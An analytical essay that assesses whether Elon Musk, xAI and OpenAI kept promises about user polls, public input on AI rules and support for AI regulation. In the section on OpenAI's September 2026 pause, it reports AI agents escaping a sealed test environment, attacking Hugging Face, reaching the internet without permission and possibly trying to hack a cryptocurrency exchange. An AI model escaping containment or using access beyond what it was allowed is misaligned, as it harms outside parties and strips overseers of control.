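Musk gave his explanation in a tweet on 22 November, quoted by Firstpost. He wrote that a "large coalition of political/social activist groups" had agreed not to starve Twitter of advertising revenue if he set up the council, and that "they broke the deal". Some groups were pressing advertisers to leave. Musk had complained on 4 November that this pressure had caused a "massive drop in revenue" even though content moderation had not changed, according to Fortune (2022).

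However, Musk's tweet of 28 October mentioned no deal, and its only condition was that the council meet first. Yael Eisenstat of the Anti-Defamation League, who attended the private meeting, told Birnbaum that the groups "got a commitment" that he would not restore anyone until he had a transparent process. She did not mention the groups giving anything in return. If there was a bargain, Musk's account of it makes the promise look worse, because he would have been offering outside judgment on speech in exchange for advertising money without telling the users whose speech would be judged.

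Musk dropped his promise of a council. Twitter already had an outside advisory panel, the Trust and Safety Council, when he took over, but the company dissolved it in December, moments before a scheduled meeting, according to *Musk's Twitter dissolves its Trust and Safety Council* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2022).

### The polls

By then he was consulting users instead. His main polls on Twitter's own affairs in late 2022 were these:

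| Dates | Question | Votes | Result | What Musk did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–19 November | Should Twitter reinstate Trump? | 15,085,458 | 51.8% yes | Restored the account the same evening |
| 23–24 November | Should Twitter offer a "general amnesty" to suspended accounts that had not broken the law or sent "egregious spam"? | About 3 million | About 72% yes | Announced that the amnesty would begin the next week |
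| 15–16 December | Should suspended journalists return "now" or "in 7 days"? | Nearly 3.7 million | 58.7% now | Restored most accounts within hours |
| 18–19 December | "Should I step down as head of Twitter?" | 17,502,391 | 57.5% yes | Announced a new chief executive almost five months later |

The figures for the Trump poll come from ABC News' *Elon Musk reinstates Donald Trump's Twitter account*, and DW's *Donald Trump's account on Twitter reappears* adds that the poll ran for 24 hours. Fortune (2022) gives the result of the amnesty poll. In both polls, users approved something Musk already favoured, since he had said before the takeover that he would relax Twitter's rules and limit permanent bans.

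The poll about suspended journalists was a harder test of Musk's willingness to defer to users. On 15 December, Twitter suspended several reporters whom he had accused of sharing his location. He first asked users whether to restore them now, tomorrow, in seven days or later. Fox News' *Elon Musk lifts Twitter suspension of journalists following poll results* reports that "now" came first, but he decided that the poll had "too many options" and ran another with only two. Users chose "now" again, and he accepted the result.

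*Elon Musk reinstates suspended journalists* (Anderson and O'Brien, 2022) reports two exceptions the next day. Linette Lopez of Business Insider, whom Twitter had suspended after the others, was still locked out. Steve Herman of Voice of America could not post until he deleted three tweets. Even so, users had overruled Musk on a matter he took personally, and most of the reporters were back on Twitter.

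### The vote to step down

Musk promised to abide by the last poll, which asked whether he should step down as Twitter's CEO. It ran for 12 hours, and users voted for him to go (Gordon, *Twitter votes for Musk to step down as CEO*, 2022). Musk did not resign at once. The next day he said he would resign when he found "someone foolish enough to take the job", but would keep running certain teams (Fortune, *Musk promises to step down as Twitter CEO*, 2022).

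Musk announced on 11 May 2023 that he had found a new chief executive, later named as the advertising executive Linda Yaccarino, and that he would become executive chairman and chief technology officer. *Elon Musk says he's found a new CEO to lead Twitter* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2023) reported that he had told a Delaware court in November 2022, a month before the poll, that he expected to "find somebody else to run Twitter over time". The poll may have hastened a change he had already said he expected to make.

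Musk may also have given up little. Royle (2023), in *She will only ever be the Twitter COO for Musk*, questioned how much authority the new chief executive would have. Musk still owned the company and ran its technology. He had asked whether to step down as "head of Twitter", which most voters probably took to mean more than a change of title, so he kept this promise only in part.

Musk made a broader promise on the day the poll opened, after an outcry over Twitter's new ban on links to rival networks. He apologised and wrote that "going forward, there will be a vote for major policy changes". He later dropped this promise. In March 2023, for example, he announced without a vote that only verified accounts, most of which would be paid for, could appear in Twitter's main recommendations.

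### Who could vote

Anyone with an account could vote in the 2022 polls. The day after the step-down poll opened, a user suggested that only subscribers to Twitter Blue, the $8-a-month paid tier, should vote on policy. Musk replied, "Good point. Twitter will make that change." Gordon (2022) pointed out in *Musk suggests major change to Twitter polls* that Twitter sold Blue in only five countries, which did not include Japan, its second-largest market.

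Musk announced the restriction again in March 2023, calling paid verification "the only realistic way" to deal with swarms of AI bots, according to DW. In September 2023 he told a user that "we are changing polls to allow votes only by verified users", NDTV reported. In October 2026 X's help page on polls listed no such requirement. The restriction seems never to have become a general rule, but within a day of losing a vote Musk had proposed to change who could vote, without asking the existing voters.

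Musk's concern about bots was reasonable. Accountable Tech, a digital rights group, bought as many as 26,261 votes on a test poll for $57 (Alba, 2022, *The people have spoken—or maybe not*). The researchers tried to buy between half a million and a million votes within 24 hours, but the sellers could not supply that many. Former Twitter staff told Alba that the company seemed to have no way to remove fake votes once a poll had closed.

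The margin for reinstating Trump was about 540,000 votes, so a bigger vote seller could have reversed the result for a few thousand dollars, though there is no evidence that anyone did. The margin in the step-down poll was about 2.6 million, far more than these sellers could deliver. Musk had been claiming that Twitter's bot problem was solved, but after that poll closed he wrote that "maybe we might still have an itsy bitsy bot problem".

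### Why an owner's poll is weak deference

Better security would not have given users much more power, because Musk decided what to ask them. He held no poll before restoring West and Tate, or when he first refused to restore the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones. A year later, he held a poll on Jones and then let him back. According to X's help page, whoever posts a poll writes the question, supplies up to four answers and sets it to run for between five minutes and seven days. An owner can wait to hold a poll until he expects to win. If he loses, he can ask again in different words, as Musk did with the journalists.

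The voters were also only those users who saw the poll and chose to answer. *Election Polls on Social Media* (2024) examined about 13,000 Twitter polls on the 2020 US presidential election, which drew some 20 million votes. It found signs of bots and questionable votes, and it found that biases in age, gender and party explained a large fraction of the variation in results. A poll of Musk's followers could easily have similar biases, and Twitter published nothing about who had voted.

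Musk's polls drew much higher turnout than Facebook's user votes. The step-down vote drew about 7% of the 238 million daily users that Twitter had reported in mid-2022, whereas Facebook's best turnout was 0.33%. But 7% would still have fallen far short of Facebook's 30% threshold, and Twitter, unlike Facebook, had no written rules that let users force a vote.

Musk followed poll results more often than Facebook did, sometimes within hours. This helped the suspended journalists, but it gave no one a right to be consulted on later decisions.

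### Musk and AI regulation

Musk was calling for AI regulation before he sought to own Twitter. In 2017 he told a meeting of US governors that AI was a rare case in which regulators should act before something went wrong. In March 2023 he signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. It also said that the decision whether to risk losing control of civilisation "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

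Musk was about to become such a leader in AI himself. He had registered the company X.AI in Nevada on 9 March, 13 days before the letter appeared, and he announced it as xAI in July. In September, he attended a private Senate meeting on AI. *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy* (Confino, 2023) quotes him as saying that there was "some chance—above zero—that AI will kill us all". He also told reporters that the industry needed a referee. In November, he released xAI's first chatbot, Grok.

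Founding xAI did not break the terms of the letter, which covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, because the first Grok was weaker than that. But a pause would have required little sacrifice from Musk, since it would have given a new company with no model time to catch up with the leading laboratories. No laboratory paused and no government required one to, so his support for a pause has not been tested.

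The best evidence in his favour is from August 2024, when California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to adopt safety plans against catastrophic harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Musk wrote on 26 August that it was "a tough call" that would upset some people, but that California "should probably pass" the bill. The State Assembly approved it two days later, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

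Musk's support for the bill passes the test used for the other companies. The bill was binding, it fitted what he had been asking for, and he backed it while the outcome was still open. It would also have burdened OpenAI, which Musk was suing at the time, and that may have been part of his motive. But xAI was building very large models too and would probably have had the same duties, and Musk could have avoided annoying much of his industry by keeping quiet.

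xAI was slower with its own safety rules. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and said that a revised version would follow within three months, but took until August. The framework leaves the decisions with xAI, so it is an ordinary safety promise. In July 2025 xAI also signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, but not the chapters on transparency and copyright.

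xAI then went to court against two state laws. On 29 December 2025 it sued to overturn California's AB 2013, which makes AI developers publish high-level summaries of their training data. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes its description of the law as a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime". In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported, because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals". By July the dispute was before a federal appeals court, where the Knight Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, filed a brief arguing that the public needs more transparency about AI systems, according to Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

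xAI filed the second suit, against Colorado, on 9 April 2026. The state's Senate Bill 24-205 requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination (PPC Land, 2026). xAI argued that the law would force developers to "embed the state's preferred views" in their systems, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). Two weeks later the US Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side, the first time it had intervened in a challenge to a state's AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

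Neither law is about catastrophic risk, so Musk can oppose both and still want the kind of regulation he has described. Suing is also a legitimate way to object, and it leaves the decision to a judge. But xAI is asking the courts to rule that the legislatures had no power to pass these laws, which goes further than disputing a fine, as Meta did in Europe.

Some of xAI's arguments would also apply beyond the two laws. Insurance Journal's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over State’s New AI Law* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that a "patchwork" of state regulation can hamper innovation, which would also apply to SB 1047 because it was a state bill. xAI also argues that California's disclosure rule violates its freedom of speech. SB 1047 would have made developers publish versions of their safety plans, and a broad ruling for xAI could make it harder for any state to require that.

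Musk has partly kept his promise to support AI regulation. He backed a strong bill that most of his competitors fought, but it was vetoed, so xAI never had to comply. His company has since tried to overturn two laws that did pass. Someone who thinks only catastrophic risk matters here could reasonably call the promise untested.

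## OpenAI's promise that the public would set limits for its models

In 2016, when OpenAI was less than a year old, Sam Altman told The New Yorker that it was working on a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a new governance board.

Seven years later, OpenAI had no elected board. In May 2023, its leaders wrote that people everywhere should democratically decide on the "bounds and defaults" of AI systems. Bounds are limits that users cannot switch off, and defaults are how a model behaves unless told otherwise. OpenAI wanted users to have a lot of control over how their AI behaves within those bounds, and it wanted "strong public oversight" of decisions to deploy the most powerful systems.

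In April, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that "key decisions about AI" should come from democratic processes and not be "just made by AI labs". He did not say which decisions were key, and the word "just" allows the labs some part in them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

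| Date | What others would decide | Who would decide | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Not specified | Representatives of "wide swaths of the world" | Elections to a governance board |
| May 2023 | The bounds and defaults of AI systems | People around the world | Not yet known. OpenAI would experiment |
| April 2026 | "Key decisions about AI" | The public, with some role for AI labs | "Democratic processes" |
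| November 2026 | How far superintelligence may exceed people | Society | Not stated, though AI labs would agree on shared limits |

Over the ten years, the promises have covered larger questions and become vaguer about how others would decide them. The May 2023 statement is the easiest of the four to check because OpenAI set up a programme to carry it out.

### Ten experiments

Three days after that statement, OpenAI's non-profit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratically deciding what rules AI systems should follow. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) required the rules to fall "within the bounds defined by the law", so the programme concerned choices the law leaves open. OpenAI did not commit to following any of the results.

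OpenAI's grant program received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts on democratic governance chose ten teams, and OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) summarises what the teams learned.

Finding out what the public wants proved hard. Many teams saw opinions change often, sometimes from one day to the next, so a single survey may not capture lasting views. People recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI, and optimists were more supportive of how the models behaved. Most teams had serious trouble reaching people with poor access to technology. A team from the Philippine news organisation Rappler ran discussion groups both in person and online, but found that speech recognition software transcribed Tagalog and other Filipino languages poorly.

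The teams also disagreed about how to turn many opinions into one rule. In every session run by the Collective Dialogues team, a few people felt strongly that it was wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason. A majority vote overruled them. Another team, Inclusive.AI, gave each person tokens to spread across several statements to show how much they cared about each one. A third used mathematical theory to choose a few positions that together represented the range of opinion.

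Collective Dialogues looked for rules that opposing groups could both accept. Every guideline it produced with US participants, including those on vaccine information, had the support of more than 72% of Democrats, of independents and of Republicans. This is good evidence that the public is not too divided to set rules for AI. But people agree more easily on a general guideline than on what a chatbot should say to a particular person, so some disagreement may have remained over how to apply the guidelines.

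Taking part also made people more likely to think that the public was capable of guiding AI. On average, 85% of participants supported a clause requesting regular updates to the chosen policy as new issues arose. To provide those updates, a company would need a permanent process rather than a one-off consultation.

In January 2024, OpenAI formed a Collective Alignment team of researchers and engineers to build a system for collecting public input on how models should behave and feeding it into the models. Under this plan the public would give input, whereas OpenAI's 2023 statement had said that people should decide.

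### The survey on the Model Spec

The team's main published work so far concerns the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people. In August 2025 the company published the results of a survey of about that size in *Collective alignment*, which opens by saying that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone.

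The participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and had originally come from more than 50. They all had to read English, although they could write in their own language. The survey worked as follows:

1. OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. It generated four answers to each, three of them meant to cover a range of realistic opinions.
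2. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts. They ranked the four answers, explained their choices and scored a list of criteria for a good answer.
3. An AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec.
4. Where the people and the model disagreed most, OpenAI looked for changes to the Spec that would narrow the gap. A researcher drafted some of them and an AI system drafted others.
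5. OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which changes to adopt.

Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI took this as a sign that the public largely agrees with its rules, but the figure is hard to interpret. If it counts pairs of answers, two random rankings would agree half the time. The ranking model had also learned from earlier data on human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that data rather than from the Spec. OpenAI acknowledged this problem and said a different model might apply the same rules differently.

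Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A public decision would matter most on these subjects, since a vote is not needed where people already agree.

OpenAI adopted some of the proposed changes, put off others and rejected the rest. Some of the changes clarified a rule's wording without altering its principle. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company updated its guidelines on generating political content.

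The internal reviewers had a reasonable case for keeping the final say. Participants saw one conversation at a time, and an answer that looks harmless in one conversation can do damage when millions of people can ask for it. OpenAI gave the example of permissive rules that would let someone manipulate people on a mass scale. But it did not check the final proposals with the participants. It could have explained the risks and asked them again, which would have shown whether they still disagreed.

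In 2023, OpenAI promised that the public would decide both the bounds and the defaults for its models. The bounds are the highest-ranked rules in the Model Spec, which users cannot override. OpenAI wrote that the higher a rule ranked, the less likely a proposed change to it was to succeed, so public input had the least influence on the bounds.

OpenAI's survey addressed the actual rules more directly than Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots, which dealt with broad principles. OpenAI turned the answers into proposed amendments to a published document, described what it did with them and released the data so that others could check its interpretation. But unlike Meta's Oversight Board, the participants had no right to a reply.

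In later work with the same prompts, OpenAI examined a step after the ranking, in which participants rated six criteria that a hypothetical answer might meet, each from −10 to 10. Such ratings can reveal a minority that cares strongly about something, which a simple majority vote hides. Participants could add their own criteria, but nobody else saw these, so the ratings don't show how many people would have shared the concern.

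OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* later described collective alignment as one of its "public feedback mechanisms". That description is accurate, because OpenAI consults the public but writes the rules itself.

### Adult content and two kinds of choice

In October 2025, seven weeks after OpenAI published the survey, Altman said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, as part of treating adults like adults. This was one of the subjects on which the public's views had differed from the Spec. When people objected, Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world".

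Altman's remark is similar to the 2023 promise in that OpenAI would not impose its values on everyone, but he was giving the choice to individual users rather than to the public.

Suppose 70% of a country's people would vote to keep sexual content out of general-purpose chatbots, and the other 30% would like to use it. If each user chooses, the 30% get what they want, and the majority can only leave the feature off for themselves. If the public decides, the 30% may have to do without. People who value personal freedom will prefer to let users choose, while people who worry about the effect on society may prefer a public decision. Choosing between these arrangements is itself a value judgment, which Altman made for everyone.

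Some parts of the decision can't be left to individual users. Someone has to decide how strict an age check should be, weighing the adults it would shut out because they can't or won't prove their age against the children it would let in. Users also can't decide individually what the model should refuse to write for anyone, or whether it should discourage a lonely person from relying on it.

Altman could answer that the public had already set limits through its laws. If elected lawmakers allow adults to read erotica, a company that forbids it is adding a moral rule that nobody voted for. This is a strong argument, and it would be odd to require a worldwide vote before a company lifts one of its own restrictions. However, OpenAI had set up its grants to find a democratic way to choose rules within what the law allows, which would have been pointless if obeying the law were enough.

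The 2023 statement left some doubt about who should set the limits. OpenAI mentioned people around the world and individual users, but it also thought individual countries should define what an AI may say. The three roles can fit together if the world agrees on a few broad limits, each country adds its own, and users choose within them. In October 2025 OpenAI announced a change to one of the limits without any such process.

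The survey could not have settled the matter either. OpenAI noted that participants had judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance, and that more consequential changes needed further deliberation and expert input. A weekend forum where participants examined those risks and then voted would have been an inexpensive way to test the 2023 promise on a narrow question. Unless a company asks the public, it makes the decision itself, whether it launches such a feature or shelves it.

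Altman's April 2026 principles also combine the two kinds of choice. Under "democratization" he promised both wide access to AI and democratic decisions about it, and under "empowerment" he promised to give users as much autonomy "as we reasonably can". Wide access gives people more to choose from but does not let them change the rules that apply to every user, and OpenAI decides how much autonomy is reasonable.

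### The essay of November 2026

A user can't choose how intelligent the world's most advanced AI should be. If one company builds a system that people cannot control, everyone is affected, including people who never use the app. It is therefore more important for the public to decide the question in the November essay than the question of adult content.

Altman and Brockman argued that even a well-behaved superintelligence could be dangerous. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control over the future. They proposed that AI labs agree on limits that could loosen over time, and that a lab must show it has adequate safeguards before passing each one.

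To measure how capable a model is, they suggested perplexity, which is a score of how well it predicts text. For each word in a passage (strictly, each word or piece of a word), the model gives a probability before it sees the answer. If the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next are p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A lower score means better prediction. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would score 10. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure a week earlier and published the company's own scores.

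A shared measure would help outsiders check whether a lab had passed a limit, if everyone used the same test passages, but it can't determine where the limit should be. Altman and Brockman wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Researchers can at least partly test that, but someone must still decide how often the monitoring may fail.

Constantin noted that the two men did not say where the first limit should be or who would check that labs obeyed it. They also did not say what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. The missing limit matters most for judging whether OpenAI kept its promise, because no OpenAI model can exceed the limit until there is a number. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning technology, called OpenAI's proposal a "fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

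That criticism is too harsh, because the essay was presented as a starting point for shared standards, and if OpenAI had fixed every detail in advance, society would have had nothing left to decide. The essay could still have named a body to decide, or a date by which OpenAI would stop if no one had decided. The 2023 statement was firmer on enforcement. It suggested that leading developers could agree to cap the yearly growth of AI capability, backed by a new international organisation.

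The essay also defers to two different groups. Society is supposed to decide how far AI may go, but AI labs are supposed to agree on the limits. The labs could settle on a limit that suits them all but that most people would think far too high. Unless a legislature or some other public body approves that limit, the companies will have deferred to one another rather than to the public.

Landymore mocked Altman for worrying about the pace of AI while running one of the biggest labs. Altman argues that a lab that slows down alone falls behind and lets less careful rivals set the pace. (Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a "speed limit" on AI the same day.) This defence has some force, but it makes OpenAI's restraint depend on its competitors. Microsoft declined to sell facial recognition to the police until there was a law, even while rivals sold it. OpenAI has not offered to observe a comparable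 limit on capability until society decides.

### The September pause

OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost", and it cited the pause as evidence that it would accept a loss for safety.

It was the second such pause in under three months. In July, OpenAI stopped training for two weeks after its agents broke out of a sealed test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cited, as a reason for caution, early signs that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety framework. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also moved resources towards safety.

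The new precautions soon failed. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes how, on 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models altogether. It said that training would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further by deliberately trying to break it.

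The pause probably put OpenAI at a disadvantage, because its rivals could keep training. But OpenAI chose to pause, set the conditions for starting again and judged for itself whether it had met them. It was also responding to a breach that had already happened. Continuing to train with a known hole in the test environment would have been reckless, particularly two months after the attack on Hugging Face. The decision is therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI would stop a model that seemed to be working well.

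Outsiders also had limited ways to check the company's account. Kahn reported that Transluce, an independent research firm, had found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and that OpenAI had not replied to questions about it. The pause counts in favour of OpenAI's safety practice but, like Anthropic's 14-day wait, did not involve deferring to anyone.

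### Kept in part, for now

OpenAI partly kept its 2023 promise to experiment with democratic ways of setting limits and defaults for its models. It spent $1 million on ten experiments, set up a team, and changed some of its rules after a survey. But none of this let the public make the decisions. OpenAI still sets the limits itself, and in the survey it gave public input the least weight on those limits.

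There is a good case for calling the promise "dropped", because OpenAI still makes the decisions it said others should make. On the other hand, every model needs some defaults, and OpenAI admitted from the start that it did not know how to let the world choose them. That excuse becomes less convincing each year. OpenAI's own grant winners showed in 2023 that people from opposing parties could agree on rules for a chatbot, but the company has not yet let such a group decide even one small question.

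The promise of November 2026 is untested. It would be tested if a legislature, or another body that OpenAI does not control, set a limit that the next model OpenAI wanted to build would exceed.

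## OpenAI's calls for regulation and its lobbying

OpenAI has promised to defer to lawmakers as well as to the public. On 16 May 2023, nine days before OpenAI offered its grants for democratic experiments, Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee to regulate companies like his. The Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), quotes Senator Richard Durbin as saying he could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". This promise is easier to test than the one to the public, because legislators have since written several bills and OpenAI has had to decide how to respond to them.

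### What Altman asked for

Altman asked for a licensing agency, safety tests before release and independent audits. He agreed with Senator Lindsey Graham that the agency should "clearly" be able to put a company out of business by taking away its licence. He could have asked for less, as Christina Montgomery of IBM did when she testified beside him. She did not think a new agency was necessary and wanted rules only for particular uses of AI.

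He also told Senator Jon Ossoff that a new law should not hold back small companies, open-source developers or researchers, and he suggested two ways to decide which models would need a license. The easier way was to require one for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. He preferred to require one for models that could do certain things, such as change people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for systems closer to artificial general intelligence, not for the models available at the time.

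Altman said that AI needed a new legal framework for liability and that "there needs to be clear responsibility by the companies" when their products do harm. He did not claim the legal immunity that social networks have for what their users post.

The other subject was which government should make the rules. Altman agreed when Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the third witness, warned that companies could not sensibly train a different model for every country or state, though nobody asked Altman directly whether states should regulate AI. He thought the United States should act first and then help set up something global, and he cited as a precedent the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities around the world.

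Six months later, Altman was more explicit about when AI should be regulated. *What Sam Altman said about AI at a CEO summit* (Mollman, 2023) reports that he thought current AI did not need heavy regulation, but that the world might want "collective global supervision" once a model could do the work of a whole company, and later of a whole country. He admitted that "you've got to regulate it later" was a hard message to get across.

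### The EU AI Act

The European Union was already writing a binding law when Altman testified. In June 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) revealed that the company had tried to weaken the draft AI Act. The main evidence was a white paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in September 2022, eight months before the Senate hearing. The white paper shows how the company reacted to a draft with real duties in it, but it is too early to show that OpenAI went back on Altman's testimony.

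Under the draft, "high-risk" AI systems had to meet strict requirements, including transparency, traceability and human oversight, according to extracts from Perrigo's article published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. OpenAI feared that the wording would classify all its general-purpose models as high-risk. A provider could avoid that classification by ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions, but would lose the exemption if it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI pointed out that this gave companies a reason not to look for misuse. It proposed exempting any provider that ruled out high-risk uses, periodically assessed how people might misuse the system, and took reasonable steps to prevent misuse.

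The objection was a good one, but OpenAI's replacement would have let each company assess itself, without the independent audits that Altman later recommended to the Senate.

OpenAI also asked the EU to rely on the draft's separate rules about disclosing AI-made content, rather than adopt an amendment that would have classed text generators as high-risk if people could mistake their output for human writing. It also asked the EU not to require a new official assessment every time a company changed a model to make it safer. Under its proposal, if such a change turned out to be harmful, the company would reverse it and have the model assessed again before reintroducing it.

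OpenAI got much of what it wanted. Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s lobbying efforts* reports that the text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 included amendments OpenAI had proposed. Parliament dropped the automatic high-risk label for general-purpose systems and set lighter duties for the large models they are built on.

The month he testified to the Senate, Altman also told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, according to the Inquirer's *OpenAI Lobbied For Weaker AI Regulations*. He later took the remark back. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, complained that AI companies ask for regulation and then refuse it when it comes as law (Today's General Counsel's *OpenAI Begged for AI Regulation and Then Lobbied to Water It Down*).

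Leufer's criticism is only partly fair. The white paper was mostly about GPT-3, which was far weaker than the systems Altman wanted to license, and OpenAI did not ask the EU to abandon the law.

### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, is a better test because it was much closer to what Altman had requested. *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) describes the bill as covering only models that cost at least $100 million to train and used more computing power than any known model. Developers had to give "reasonable assurance" that such a model would not cause a catastrophe, meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and had to be able to shut it down in an emergency. *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California’s AI Safety Bill* (McKay) adds that they had to test it for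 catastrophic risks before release. A later version included yearly audits by outsiders.

SB 1047 contained the tests and audits from Altman's list and spared smaller developers. It also fitted the narrower version in his written answers, which supported licensing only for "future generations" of the most capable models. The bill was milder than his plan in one important way, because it would not have required developers to get a licence.

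At first OpenAI took no public position, although TechNet, a trade group to which it belonged, opposed the bill. On 21 August 2024 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener to oppose it too. In the letter, OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of making frontier AI safe but argued that the rules should be federal. It had several reasons:

- The risks that most concerned the bill's supporters, such as biological and nuclear weapons, are matters of national security, and the relevant experts work for federal agencies.
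- States would compete with those agencies for scarce staff.
- A patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and companies might leave California.

The first argument is serious, because a state attorney general is not well placed to judge whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent. The claimed threat to California's economy is less convincing, because the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, wherever it was based.

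Kwon barely criticized the duties themselves in his letter. He did not argue that the tests were impossible or that the bill covered the wrong models. If OpenAI objected only to a state imposing the rules, it should have been keen to see the same rules in a federal bill.

The letter names three federal bills that OpenAI supported. One would have given the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, the backing of Congress. The other two concerned AI education and access to research resources. As OpenAI described them, none would have required it to test a model or given an official the power to stop a release. The letter also cites President Biden's executive order on AI and companies' voluntary commitments to the White House.

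Lovely reported that Wiener also preferred "one strong federal law" but did not expect Congress to pass one. Lovely also pointed out that Republicans had promised to reverse the executive order, so a company that told California to wait for federal rules might have been asking it to wait for rules that would never come. After Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, OpenAI had no state law of this kind to oppose and could have worked toward a federal one.

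### Preemption and a different testimony

In January 2025 Donald Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI. About two months later OpenAI urged the new administration in a 15-page submission to prevent states from regulating AI, according to CTech's *AI giants reverse course, push Trump to roll back regulations*. OpenAI also wanted access to federal data and the right to train on copyrighted work, and warned that China would otherwise win.

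OpenAI offered to work with the federal government in a voluntary partnership in return for relief from state laws. If the administration had agreed, the most powerful models would have faced neither state rules nor binding federal ones. OpenAI was asking for less regulation, whereas in 2024 it had said it preferred a different regulator.

Altman testified to the Senate again on 8 May 2025, this time before its Commerce Committee. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, summarised the message from Altman and three other executives as a plea for a hands-off approach. One of the three, Brad Smith of Microsoft, had asked Congress for a facial recognition law in 2018. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman now wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Tech Brew (2025) quoted him as saying that "we need the space to innovate and to move quickly".

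Altman's position changed most clearly in his answer to Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman. Cruz asked how harmful it would be for America to adopt a heavy-handed system of prior government approval for AI, as he thought Europe had. Altman said it would be "disastrous". Two years earlier, he had put licensing, which is a form of prior approval, first on his list.

Cruz's question was loaded, and it was about AI in general, while Altman had wanted licences only for the most powerful models. Someone could consistently support licences for those models and oppose broader regulation. But Altman had carefully explained that distinction to senators in 2023, and he did not make it in his answer to Cruz.

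Altman's defenders can argue that competition from China had grown. The Chinese company DeepSeek had recently trained an advanced model with far less computing power than American firms used, and Altman told the committee that the US lead was "not a huge amount of time". This is a stronger reason to worry about slow or clumsy rules than to give up on licensing, because senators had already raised Chinese AI research in 2023 and Altman had responded by calling for standards with global effect.

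The mood in Washington had changed at least as much. When Altman asked for regulation in 2023, the senators he addressed wanted to regulate. By 2025, when he asked for freedom, he was addressing a chairman who wanted to leave the industry alone. Marcus (2025), in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, concluded that Altman is very good at telling people what they want to hear, and doubted that he had meant what he said in 2023. Marcus overstates his case when he writes that Altman was trying to stop any meaningful regulation. Outsiders cannot know what Altman believed, but a promise to accept regulation is unreliable if it depends on the audience.

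### Two more state bills

In September 2025, a year after the fight over SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, a weaker bill from Wiener. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a safety framework, release information about each new frontier model, and report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require a licence, an outside audit or approval before release.

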